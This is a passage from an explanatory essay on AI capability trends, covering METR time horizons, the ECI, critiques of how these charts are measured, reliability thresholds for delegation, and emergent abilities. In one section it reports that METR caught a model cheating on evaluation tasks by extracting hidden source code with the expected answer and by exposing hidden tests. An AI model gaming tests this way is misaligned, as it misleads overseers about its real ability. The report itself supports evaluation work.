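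### The case for a curve that levels off

None of Epoch AI's eight curves flattens towards a ceiling. In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve that does flatten fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential one. They used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose growth speeds up until an inflection point and then slows as it approaches a ceiling. They fitted it to the horizons, in minutes, of 15 record-setting models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper.

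A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 and Grok 4, released shortly before and after the inflection point, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling is roughly three and a half hours.

This sigmoid failed as a forecast within months, as later models went well past its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same original tasks, though the lower end of its interval was 1.8 hours. The lower end of METR's interval is 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 hours for Mythos Preview. METR measured those two on the newer tasks, which raised the horizons of other recent models by up to 55%, but raising the ceiling by 55% would put it at only about five and a half hours.

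Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which reasoning multiplies the ability of the underlying language model:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning ability each follow a sigmoid over time, with γ₁ and γ₂ setting how much each contributes. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. In this fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

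Up to that point, both forecasts were too low. Extending METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives only about six hours by July 2026, which is below the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview. The predicted plateau has not appeared since then either. According to Newsroom America, METR found in its November tests that some abilities were still growing exponentially, and the ECI record has risen by more than three points since June.

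The argument behind the model is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues proved that when several technologies multiply one another and each follows a sigmoid, their product can grow exponentially for a long time. In the simplest version, with k such technologies, the product at first grows like e^(kx), where x is time. The growth rate falls as each technology levels off, and the product levels off when the last one does. A long record of exponential growth therefore doesn't guarantee another year of it, because the growth may depend on new technologies arriving in time to replace the old ones.

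But in that simple version, the growth rate can only fall. METR's horizon grew faster after 2024, so something new must have added to the growth, and in the fitted model that is reasoning. If progress doesn't level off when the model predicts, one can always suppose that another breakthrough has arrived. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot forecast breakthroughs and leave that to people who know the field.

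They also acknowledge that they scored their curves on the same data they used to fit them. Their simple sigmoid had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. But they had fitted the sigmoid to minimise that error, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm. They say they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

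In its original study, METR found that an exponential fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola. METR does not fit a sigmoid, because the early part of the curve cannot determine where it will level off. The table below illustrates this with three curves that start at one hour and at first double about every four months.

| Years from the start | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
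|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 hours | 7.9 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 60 hours | 39 hours |
| 3 | 512 hours | 339 hours | 84 hours |

After the first year the three curves are half an hour apart, while METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from two hours to eight. No fitting method could distinguish the curves with measurements that rough. This also limits METR's own conclusion, because data too rough to locate a ceiling cannot rule one out. There could be a ceiling a few doublings above today's best model even though no slowdown has appeared so far.

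### One step up, or continuing acceleration

The ECI and METR's horizon both provide strong evidence of a faster rate since 2024. It remains unclear whether the rate rose once and then held steady or is still rising.

The falling doubling times in METR's table could reflect either a single change in rate in 2024 or continuing acceleration. If the rate changed only once, a line fitted from 2019 would average the slow years with the fast ones, and each later start would leave out more of the slow years, which would shorten the doubling time.

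The best ECI score seems to have risen at a steady rate since September 2024. A straight line fits the 13 models in the record well, though it could hide a gentle upward curve. Comparing the rates between individual models is less reliable, because the result depends more on which models are chosen. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, which shows no real acceleration. But it rose by 9.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 Pro and by 18.2 from GPT-5 Pro to Fable 5, which is nearly twice as fast.

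A gentle acceleration would take a long time to detect. Suppose the true rate is 14 points a year now and rises by 2.8 points, a fifth of its present value, each year. The best score would be only 1.4 points above the straight line after one year and 5.6 points above it after two. Both gaps are smaller than Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, Claude Fable 5, which is more than six points wide. The choice between the curve and the straight line makes little difference to a one-year plan, since 1.4 points corresponds to a time horizon about a fifth longer, but it would matter a great deal over three or four years.

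A sharper acceleration should show up sooner. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR has estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the public ECI sped up by the same factor, it would gain more than 26 points a year, and a new record would be well above the straight line within months. Epoch AI's line reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a model that sets a new record. A record above that range would be evidence against a single step, and one below it would be the first clear sign of a slowdown since reasoning models arrived.

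## Checking whether the test itself produces the trend

A straight line on the ECI chart means that the best score has risen steadily. Ability may not have risen steadily, because the same gain in score can reflect a larger gain in ability on some parts of the scale than on others. The newest points can also be wrong, which would bend the end of the line, where forecasters look for a change.

### Uneven units

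Lewis argued in an August 2026 essay that no measure of AI ability has equal steps. The argument starts from two links, one between a test score and the skill the test measures, and one between that skill and the ability people care about. Loose links are enough for ranking, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. But nobody would conclude that the first person is 50% better, because that would require both links to be almost exact.

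Early thermometers had a mild form of this problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand perfectly evenly as they warm, so a scale based on one differs slightly from a scale based on the other. Physicists solved this by gradually improving their instruments and their theory of heat, using each to refine the other. AI research has no comparable theory and few fixed points like freezing and boiling, and its measures differ from one another much more than mercury and alcohol thermometers do.

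Lewis finds IQ a closer comparison. Makers of traditional IQ tests rank people by their total score and then fit the ranks to a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the test-makers chose that convention. The ECI's logistic curve is a similar convention. Under it, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%. Other curves fit the scores about as well and would give different gaps. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since it mostly affects the gaps between neighbouring models.

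Equal gains in hours are not equal gains in ability, even though every hour is the same length. Claude Opus 4.6 has more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, so if ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier progress in AI combined. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to completing about six percentage points more of the tasks.

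### Could one fault bend both charts?

The ECI and METR's horizon both speed up in 2024, but Lewis suspects they share a fault, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. From 2024 researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so the same gain in ability raises the score more. Epoch AI's equation corrects for slope, but the correction works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shape, which Lewis doubts.

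METR's suite also shifts from one kind of task to another. Tasks that take people less than 30 seconds make up roughly the first quarter of the suite, and scores rise faster once models have got past them. A long task is something like a chain of short ones, so a small improvement on each step produces a larger improvement on the whole task. If a model's success rate on each step goes from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting through ten steps in a row goes from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would then look like a speed-up when the tasks change from single steps to chains.

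WeirdML is a single benchmark with no join, and it shows no speed-up, which fits this account. The result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions. Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive", since the slopes would look the same if the newer benchmarks really were sharper and the equation had corrected for them properly.

Record-setting models alone can't show whether the join or reasoning training causes the bend, because they reach each score at only one date. Weaker models reach the same scores later. If the join causes the bend, a series of small or cheap models should also start improving faster when it reaches the score at the join, even if that happens a year later. If reasoning training causes the bend, each series should start improving faster when its developers adopt that training, whatever its score at the time.

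The answer matters more for understanding past progress than for forecasting next year's. If Lewis is right, underlying progress through 2024 was steadier than either chart suggests. But the fault would not explain the growth since then, most of which researchers have measured on the newer kind of task.

### What survives if only the order counts

Even if we trust a measure only to rank models correctly, the run of ECI records since September 2024 still shows that the frontier kept advancing, and the summer of 2026, when no release beat Claude Fable 5, still counts as a pause. But a ranking can't support any claim about the size of the gains, such as that progress doubled in speed in 2024 or that a particular model was a big leap.

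Counting new records doesn't recover the rate of progress, because a company can split one large improvement into many small releases. Lewis also found that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks looks much like the chart of scores. The ECI's smooth upward slope is therefore not evidence that each point represents the same amount of improvement.

This objection affects dates less, because one can record when a model first did a particular kind of work nine times out of ten without any scale of ability. METR's doubling time also still holds as a statement about human working hours, and Epoch AI's forecast of the ECI record was still a good forecast of a score. The objection weakens "equal index points per year" more than the other three readings of "steady".

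Many decisions don't require the points on a scale to be equal. For example, a company that wants to know when models will be able to carry out a certain cyberattack needs to know what score that takes and when models will reach it. Lewis likewise recommends arguing about specific outcomes where possible, and thinks economic indicators are perhaps the least bad summary of AI in general.

### A statistical reanalysis of METR's data

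In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They compared three ways of predicting success:

- The baseline keeps METR's assumption and gives all AI models the same slope. METR had tried this version itself and found that it predicted better than separate slopes.
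- Model 1 replaces the straight relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Longer tasks can never become easier on average, but the curve can be steep in some places and flat in others.
- Model 2 also gives every task its own hidden difficulty. It allows for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs of the same task.

In 83% of cases, an AI model either succeeded in all its runs at a task or failed in all of them, compared with about 60% expected from the baseline. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than adding a new one.

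Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly held back about a fifth of the task families and predicted the results on them. Both new statistical models beat the baseline on all twelve accuracy measures. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from predictions for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the three methods give nearly the same curves.

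Growth remains exponential under all three methods. None of them uses release dates, so the exponential trend can't come from an assumption about time. Nguyen and Fithian give no new doubling time. The long-run rate probably changes little, because the largest corrections are in the middle of the record. A trend that starts in 2023 could change more, because it starts among the affected models.

They also found that METR's published horizons, after rescaling, match Model 2's ability scores almost perfectly, and more closely than they match Model 2's own horizons. METR's chart may therefore track a general ability score better than it tracks hours. If so, Lewis's objection applies again, because the spacing between such scores depends on the assumed curve. There is also no reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours, the limit of these data, to follow the same pattern.

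### Few long tasks, with uncertain lengths

The newest time horizons are based on the least data. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, and it treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The listed task lengths can also be odd. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's data list the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

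In a METR research note (2026), Alexander Barry estimated that about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the tasks with the longest listed times. Many of those tasks will be shorter than listed, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long.

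Barry tried several changes on Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out the public tasks and correct for errors | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks shorten the horizon, which looks paradoxical. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been trivial. To fit those failures, METR's curve has to slope gently, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% sooner. All the results are within METR's interval for the model, though the last is at its lower edge. Barry stresses that the correction for errors is very rough and could plausibly be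 anything from zero to a 60% cut.

Such errors change the trend only if they vary with task length. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original study, replied for METR in January 2026 that the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even errors that grow with task length would hardly affect the doubling time.

Kwa's argument holds for the long record but not for the recent one. Over the long record, the horizon grew 10,000-fold, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks are half as long as listed, the number of doublings falls to 12.3 and the doubling time is 8% longer. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew only about twelvefold, or 3.6 doublings. The same error would reduce that to 2.6, and the doubling time would be nearly 40% longer. Kwa accepts a version of this point from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who warned that errors in the long tasks could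 mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, goes much further and concludes that the chart cannot be fixed. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors on tasks from METR's own code. Witkin argues that experts would save little time on very short tasks and much more on long ones, so the true trend is shallower.

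That is a real weakness, but only an enormous error would flatten the curve. If experts were no faster on the shortest tasks and ten times faster on the longest, about 10 of the 13.3 doublings would remain, and the doubling time would rise from seven months to a little over nine. METR did not give Transformer a comment before publication, but Kwa has acknowledged that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors and says that consistency mattered most.

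Witkin also complains that METR's intervals leave out uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler has since added it, and the intervals for the models' horizons widened by only 14%. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. Long tasks would then seem to take less time than an average professional would need, and the measured growth would be too slow, the opposite of what Witkin predicts.

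### A handful of tasks can move a model

In a December 2025 post, *How to game the METR plot*, the blogger shash42 pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks and none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and its horizon of 59 minutes was a compromise between the two results. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes visibly change a model's horizon. A co-author of METR's study replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of their own list of weaknesses.

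The post also argues that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, fitted a different curve to the models' results, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter got a similar trend with a method that assumes no particular curve. So this criticism fails, but the one about the 14 tasks still holds.

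If a result depends on a few tasks, removing them should change it sharply. Without the public tasks, roughly half of the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, measured in doublings, disappears. Nearly all of that difference comes from four machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86% and 100%. The gain is probably genuine, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on these problems and the model is strong at similar ones elsewhere, but any argument for acceleration based on that jump relies heavily on these four problems.

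### Training for the test, and cheating on it

The "gaming" that shash42 describes need not be deliberate. HCAST's task descriptions are public, and many of the tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. Developers want models to be good at these, so ordinary training can raise the horizon faster than it raises general ability. Kwa agrees that this is hard to avoid. Any task a computer can score can also become a training task, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do.

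If models had memorised answers, they would do better on public tasks than on private ones. Witkin identified 35 of the HCAST task families in METR's original suite and found some risk of memorisation in 21, including 11 with public solutions. Barry's check is fairly reassuring, because leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of version 1.1, changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, sometimes upwards. But this check can't detect training on similar problems, which would improve results on private tasks too. Detecting that requires a test that developers had little reason to train for. WeirdML is the closest to such a test among Epoch AI's four measures, and it is the only one that shows no speed-up.

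Models can also score well without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put code into its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests.

| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
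|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest and lowest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year and a half of progress at one doubling every 131 days. This difference comes entirely from the choice of scoring rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Its usual rule can understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Undetected cheating makes ability look greater than it is, and if it becomes more common with each generation, the trend will look too steep.

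The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and few penalties for a single mistake. Witkin notes that METR's original study itself reported that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. The trend would be misleading if success on messy tasks were also rising more slowly, but a low success rate alone doesn't make it wrong. The possibility of slower progress is one reason to include open-ended tasks like those METR added in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed that change but said much more work was needed.

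### Checks for any capability chart

- Redraw the chart with a different vertical scale, such as logarithms or plain ranks. A conclusion that disappears depends on the choice of units.
- Find out whether a bend coincides with a change of tasks. If it does, see whether weaker models bend at the same score or on the same date.
- Count the tasks near the newest point, and ask how many of their difficulties somebody measured.
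- Remove one group of tasks at a time, starting with the public ones. If most of a jump goes with one group, wait for the next model before calling it a change of pace.
- Ask whether a suspected error affects every point equally or grows along the scale, since only the second kind changes the slope.
- Look for the score under each way of counting runs that broke the rules.
- Compare the trend with one from a test that developers had little reason to train for.

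## How a rising score turns into new kinds of task

A trend that passes these checks still describes only a score, but employers and safety teams want to know when models will take on a particular kind of work. People hand over a task only once a model is reliable enough at it. Models can therefore improve at a task for years without anyone delegating it to them, then become reliable enough within months.

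### How reliable is reliable enough

The required reliability depends on what a failure costs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats the decision as a trade-off between the chance of success and the costs of doing the work, checking it and correcting it. In a simplified version, checking catches every failure and the person then does the task from scratch. Delegating pays if

chance of success > (cost of running the model + cost of checking) / cost of doing the task oneself

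Suppose a task takes a person four hours and the model costs almost nothing to run. If checking takes one hour, delegating saves time on average at success rates above 25%. If checking takes three hours, the threshold is 75%. Without checking, the threshold can be far higher. If delegation saves $200 and an unnoticed failure costs $20,000, the model has to succeed more than 99% of the time. The same model can be well above the threshold for code with automatic tests and far below it for payments nobody reviews.

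Many tasks also consist of steps that all have to go right. If the steps succeed or fail independently and the model never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing the task is the product of its chances of getting each step right.

| Success per step | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
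| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An employer who wants a model to complete the ten-step task 80% of the time needs it to succeed at each step about 98% of the time. A model that improves from 80% to 90% per step is still too unreliable for this employer, but it becomes useful if it reaches 99%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate: ln(success rate) / ln(success per step). For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% per step and 138 at 99.5%. The gain of half a percentage point would look like saturation on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can do.

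They also tested how models carry out long chains of steps. The models got a list of words with a number for each, then had to look up one word after another and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model, almost always got the first step right, but within 15 steps more than half of its runs contained an error. When the researchers put wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier work, its later steps got worse. Reasoning models did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps in a single reply without writing out its reasoning. R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. In this test at least, a new training method brought a much larger jump than gradual improvement would have.

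### The wait for higher reliability

METR's tasks aren't divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive minute the task would take a human. If so, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the 50% horizon works like a radioactive half-life. The 50% horizon then determines the horizon at any other success rate. Combined with how fast horizons are growing, this gives the time between one AI model reaching 50% on a task and a later one reaching a higher rate.

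| Required success rate | Horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 1/70 | 43 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 66 months | 38 months |

The first row is somewhat optimistic, because METR's measured 80% horizons are less than a third as long as its 50% horizons. The other rows are extrapolations.

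Ord has since come to think that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether this is true. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the risky ones account for most of the early failures, and the average risk appears to fall even when it is constant within every task. Zhao also gave two open reasoning models the same problem at two lengths. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the same first steps when the problem had twice as many steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists that the models had to read. Per-step success measured on short tasks can therefore overestimate per-step success on long ones.

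Evidence is mixed on whether reliability is keeping up with ability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so higher reliability came later but grew at about the same pace. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks, found that 24 months of rapid gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Much more accurate models still gave different results on repeated runs and when instructions were reworded, and they often failed to predict when they were likely to succeed.

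Both findings can be true, because the 80% horizon is based on an average over tasks. A model can average 80% by always succeeding on four tasks out of five, and METR's data are closer to this pattern than to an 80% chance on each task. An employer who can tell which tasks the model will succeed on can delegate those straight away, but otherwise has to check all of its work or wait to delegate.

### When the threshold arrives slowly

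How suddenly a type of task becomes worth delegating depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.7 and a time horizon that doubles every four months, the success rate on a task rises from 50% to 90% in about 13 months.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found a much flatter curve. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 models on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, measured in log-odds as in the paper's forecast,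 going from 50% to 90% would take about six years.

Mertens and colleagues' data also give a doubling time of 2.7 months for task length, shorter than most of METR's estimates. Success rates in their data fall only slightly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which the success rate is 50%. They therefore prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates. Unless success rates fall steeply with task length, a short doubling time doesn't mean that AI is quickly becoming usable for new types of task.

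The flat curve may not hold for agents, because the survey's tasks were self-contained and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or using software. But rough estimates of task length probably don't explain the difference from METR's results, since Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for it.

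### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about whether abilities appear suddenly well before METR's chart. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of the paper's dozens of examples was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a broadly similar design and about eight times the training compute.

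Arithmetic became the standard example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute, gives scores for adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced many such jumps to the scoring. An addition counts as correct only if every digit is right, so the score behaves like the ten-step task above. If the answer has four digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. The smallest model would already be getting about a third of the digits right, despite scoring only 1%.

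They tested this explanation in several ways:

- When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic turned into smooth curves.
- When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance.
- On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.
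- They produced sudden "abilities" in image models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

Berti and colleagues think this explains less than it seems to. Partial credit can reward answers that are far off. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. Schaeffer and colleagues also set a very high bar for calling a jump emergent. Their cut-off was 100, but scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four successively larger models would get only 8.5 on their measure. Some jumps still appear with smooth scoring, including one in translation from French to English. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but pointed out that jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an answer doesn't have several parts.

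All-or-nothing scoring often suits someone deciding whether to delegate a task, because a bookkeeper has no use for a sum with only three of its four digits correct. Usable abilities can still arrive suddenly in practice, but Schaeffer and colleagues' result means that a forecaster who tracks partial success can sometimes see them coming.

### What later work added

Research since 2025 suggests that some jumps in ability are real but partly random. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that, at each size, differed only in their random starting values. Near the size at which an ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned it and those that had not, with few in between. The share that had learned it rose smoothly with size. A chart with one model per size can therefore show a sudden jump or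 a gradual rise, depending on the models' random starting values. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score, so the scoring rule did not create them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a mechanism for some of these jumps. They followed ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Abilities such as repeating an earlier sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run, and on average earlier in larger models. Each time, the model had just learned an attention pattern, meaning which earlier words to draw on when predicting the next one. When the researchers copied the new pattern into a version of the model saved shortly before the jump, that version could also do most of the task, which is strong evidence of a real change inside the model.

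According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang found no such jumps when they examined two sets of finished open models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, on twelve benchmarks. They saw only gradual changes with model size. This finding is consistent with those jumps if individual skills arrive abruptly and a benchmark averages over many skills and many models.

These experiments used models thousands of times smaller than today's frontier models, and the results became less random as the models got larger. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten of Baherwani and colleagues' runs learned the repetition task. But a developer usually does only one full training run of a frontier model, so an ability that models of that size can only just learn may appear one generation earlier or later by chance.

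### Skills learned in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest how smooth progress can consist of many small jumps. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. In their model, training teaches the most often needed pieces first, and the kth piece in that order is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

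The model's loss is then an average over a huge number of pieces. Each piece the model learns lowers the loss slightly, so the curve looks smooth. The part of the loss above its lowest possible value is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of pieces learned. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in a family of open language models.

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size. If learning each piece takes a fixed number of examples, n grows as the amount of training data to the power 1/(α+1). Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so ten times as much compute gives about three times as many pieces, if it is split so that neither model size nor data alone limits n.

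| Change in scale | Pieces learned | Fall in avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the parameters, with ample data | 10 times as many | 17% |
| 10 times the data, with ample parameters | 8.4 times as many | 16% |
| 10 times the compute, split between them | 3 times as many | 9% |

A model with 1,000 pieces would gain about 2,000 more from the first tenfold increase in compute and 6,000 from the next. Each tenfold increase therefore adds three times as many new skills as the last, while the loss falls only slightly. The new skills are also rarer, with piece number 3,000 needed about a third as often as piece number 1,000.

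Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, where the networks learned each subtask suddenly while the average loss fell smoothly. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Predictions of most words improved at several model sizes, which could mean that each prediction depends on many pieces or that learning is gradual. When the researchers sorted a small model's predictions into skills, the frequency of the skills fell with rank at an exponent of about 1.24 instead of the expected 1.08, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

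Other theories modify this account. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar distribution of subtasks from basic assumptions about data, but in its model networks learn them gradually and in parallel. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the time needed to learn n skills can be proportional to n. Ten times the training steps would then yield ten times the skills instead of 8.4 times, a difference that hardly matters when α is this small.

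Each of these pieces is also much smaller than a type of task. For example, Michaud and colleagues found one for continuing a numerical sequence. If a task requires five unrelated pieces, a model that has learned half of all the relevant pieces can do about 3% of such tasks, and one that has learned 90% can do 59%. The theory covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, developers choose the tasks, so models may not learn skills in the order they would from ordinary text.

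### An invented example: counting task types

As the horizon grows steadily, the number of new task types it brings depends on how many types there are at each length. Nobody has a complete list of task types, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 types whose lengths follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step is a doubling. The median is 32 hours and the standard deviation is three doublings, so about two thirds of the types take between 4 and 256 hours. The horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. A type counts as gained when the horizon reaches its length.

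| Time | Horizon | Task types gained in total | New in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 48 | – |
| Year 1 | 8 hours | 252 | 205 |
| Year 2 | 64 hours | 631 | 378 |
| Year 3 | 512 hours | 909 | 278 |
| Year 4 | 4,096 hours | 990 | 81 |

The horizon's doubling time stays constant, but the number of new task types nearly doubles in the second year, then falls by almost four fifths over the next two years. Someone counting task types would report an acceleration and then a slump. New types appear fastest after 20 months, when the horizon passes the median task length.

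Requiring higher reliability delays the same pattern. With the slope of 0.7 used earlier, 90% reliability comes about 13 months after 50%, and the yearly gains become 40, 195, 375 and 288. A company that insists on 90% would see very little change in the first year. With a doubling time of seven months, the gains are about 90, 160, 220 and 210, so slower progress makes the gains steadier in the later years.

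The result depends heavily on the 32-hour median. In Mertens and colleagues' survey, most tasks took between one and ten hours. A median of three hours and a standard deviation of two doublings would fit their data better and give gains of 546, 226 and 14 over three years. But the survey leaves out long projects, so it provides little evidence about how many types of task remain at the upper end.

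The biggest assumption is that the list of task types is fixed, which guarantees that the flow of new types eventually stops. But people invent new work, and cheap AI labour may make projects worthwhile that nobody would attempt today. A constant doubling time produces a constant flow only if every doubling of task length contains the same number of types. If the 1,000 types were spread evenly over 15 doublings, from one hour to about 16 working years, models would gain 200 a year for five years.

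The example also assumes that length alone determines when a model can do a task. If types of task of the same length instead vary in difficulty for AI, with a standard deviation of another three doublings, models will be able to do some long types early and some short ones late, and the gains even out to about 200, 275, 235 and 125. That calculation still treats each type's difficulty as independent of the others'. If many types depend on the same missing ability, such as reading images or learning from months of experience with one employer, a longer horizon won't be enough to make them possible. They will become possible at about the same time, once a model has that ability.

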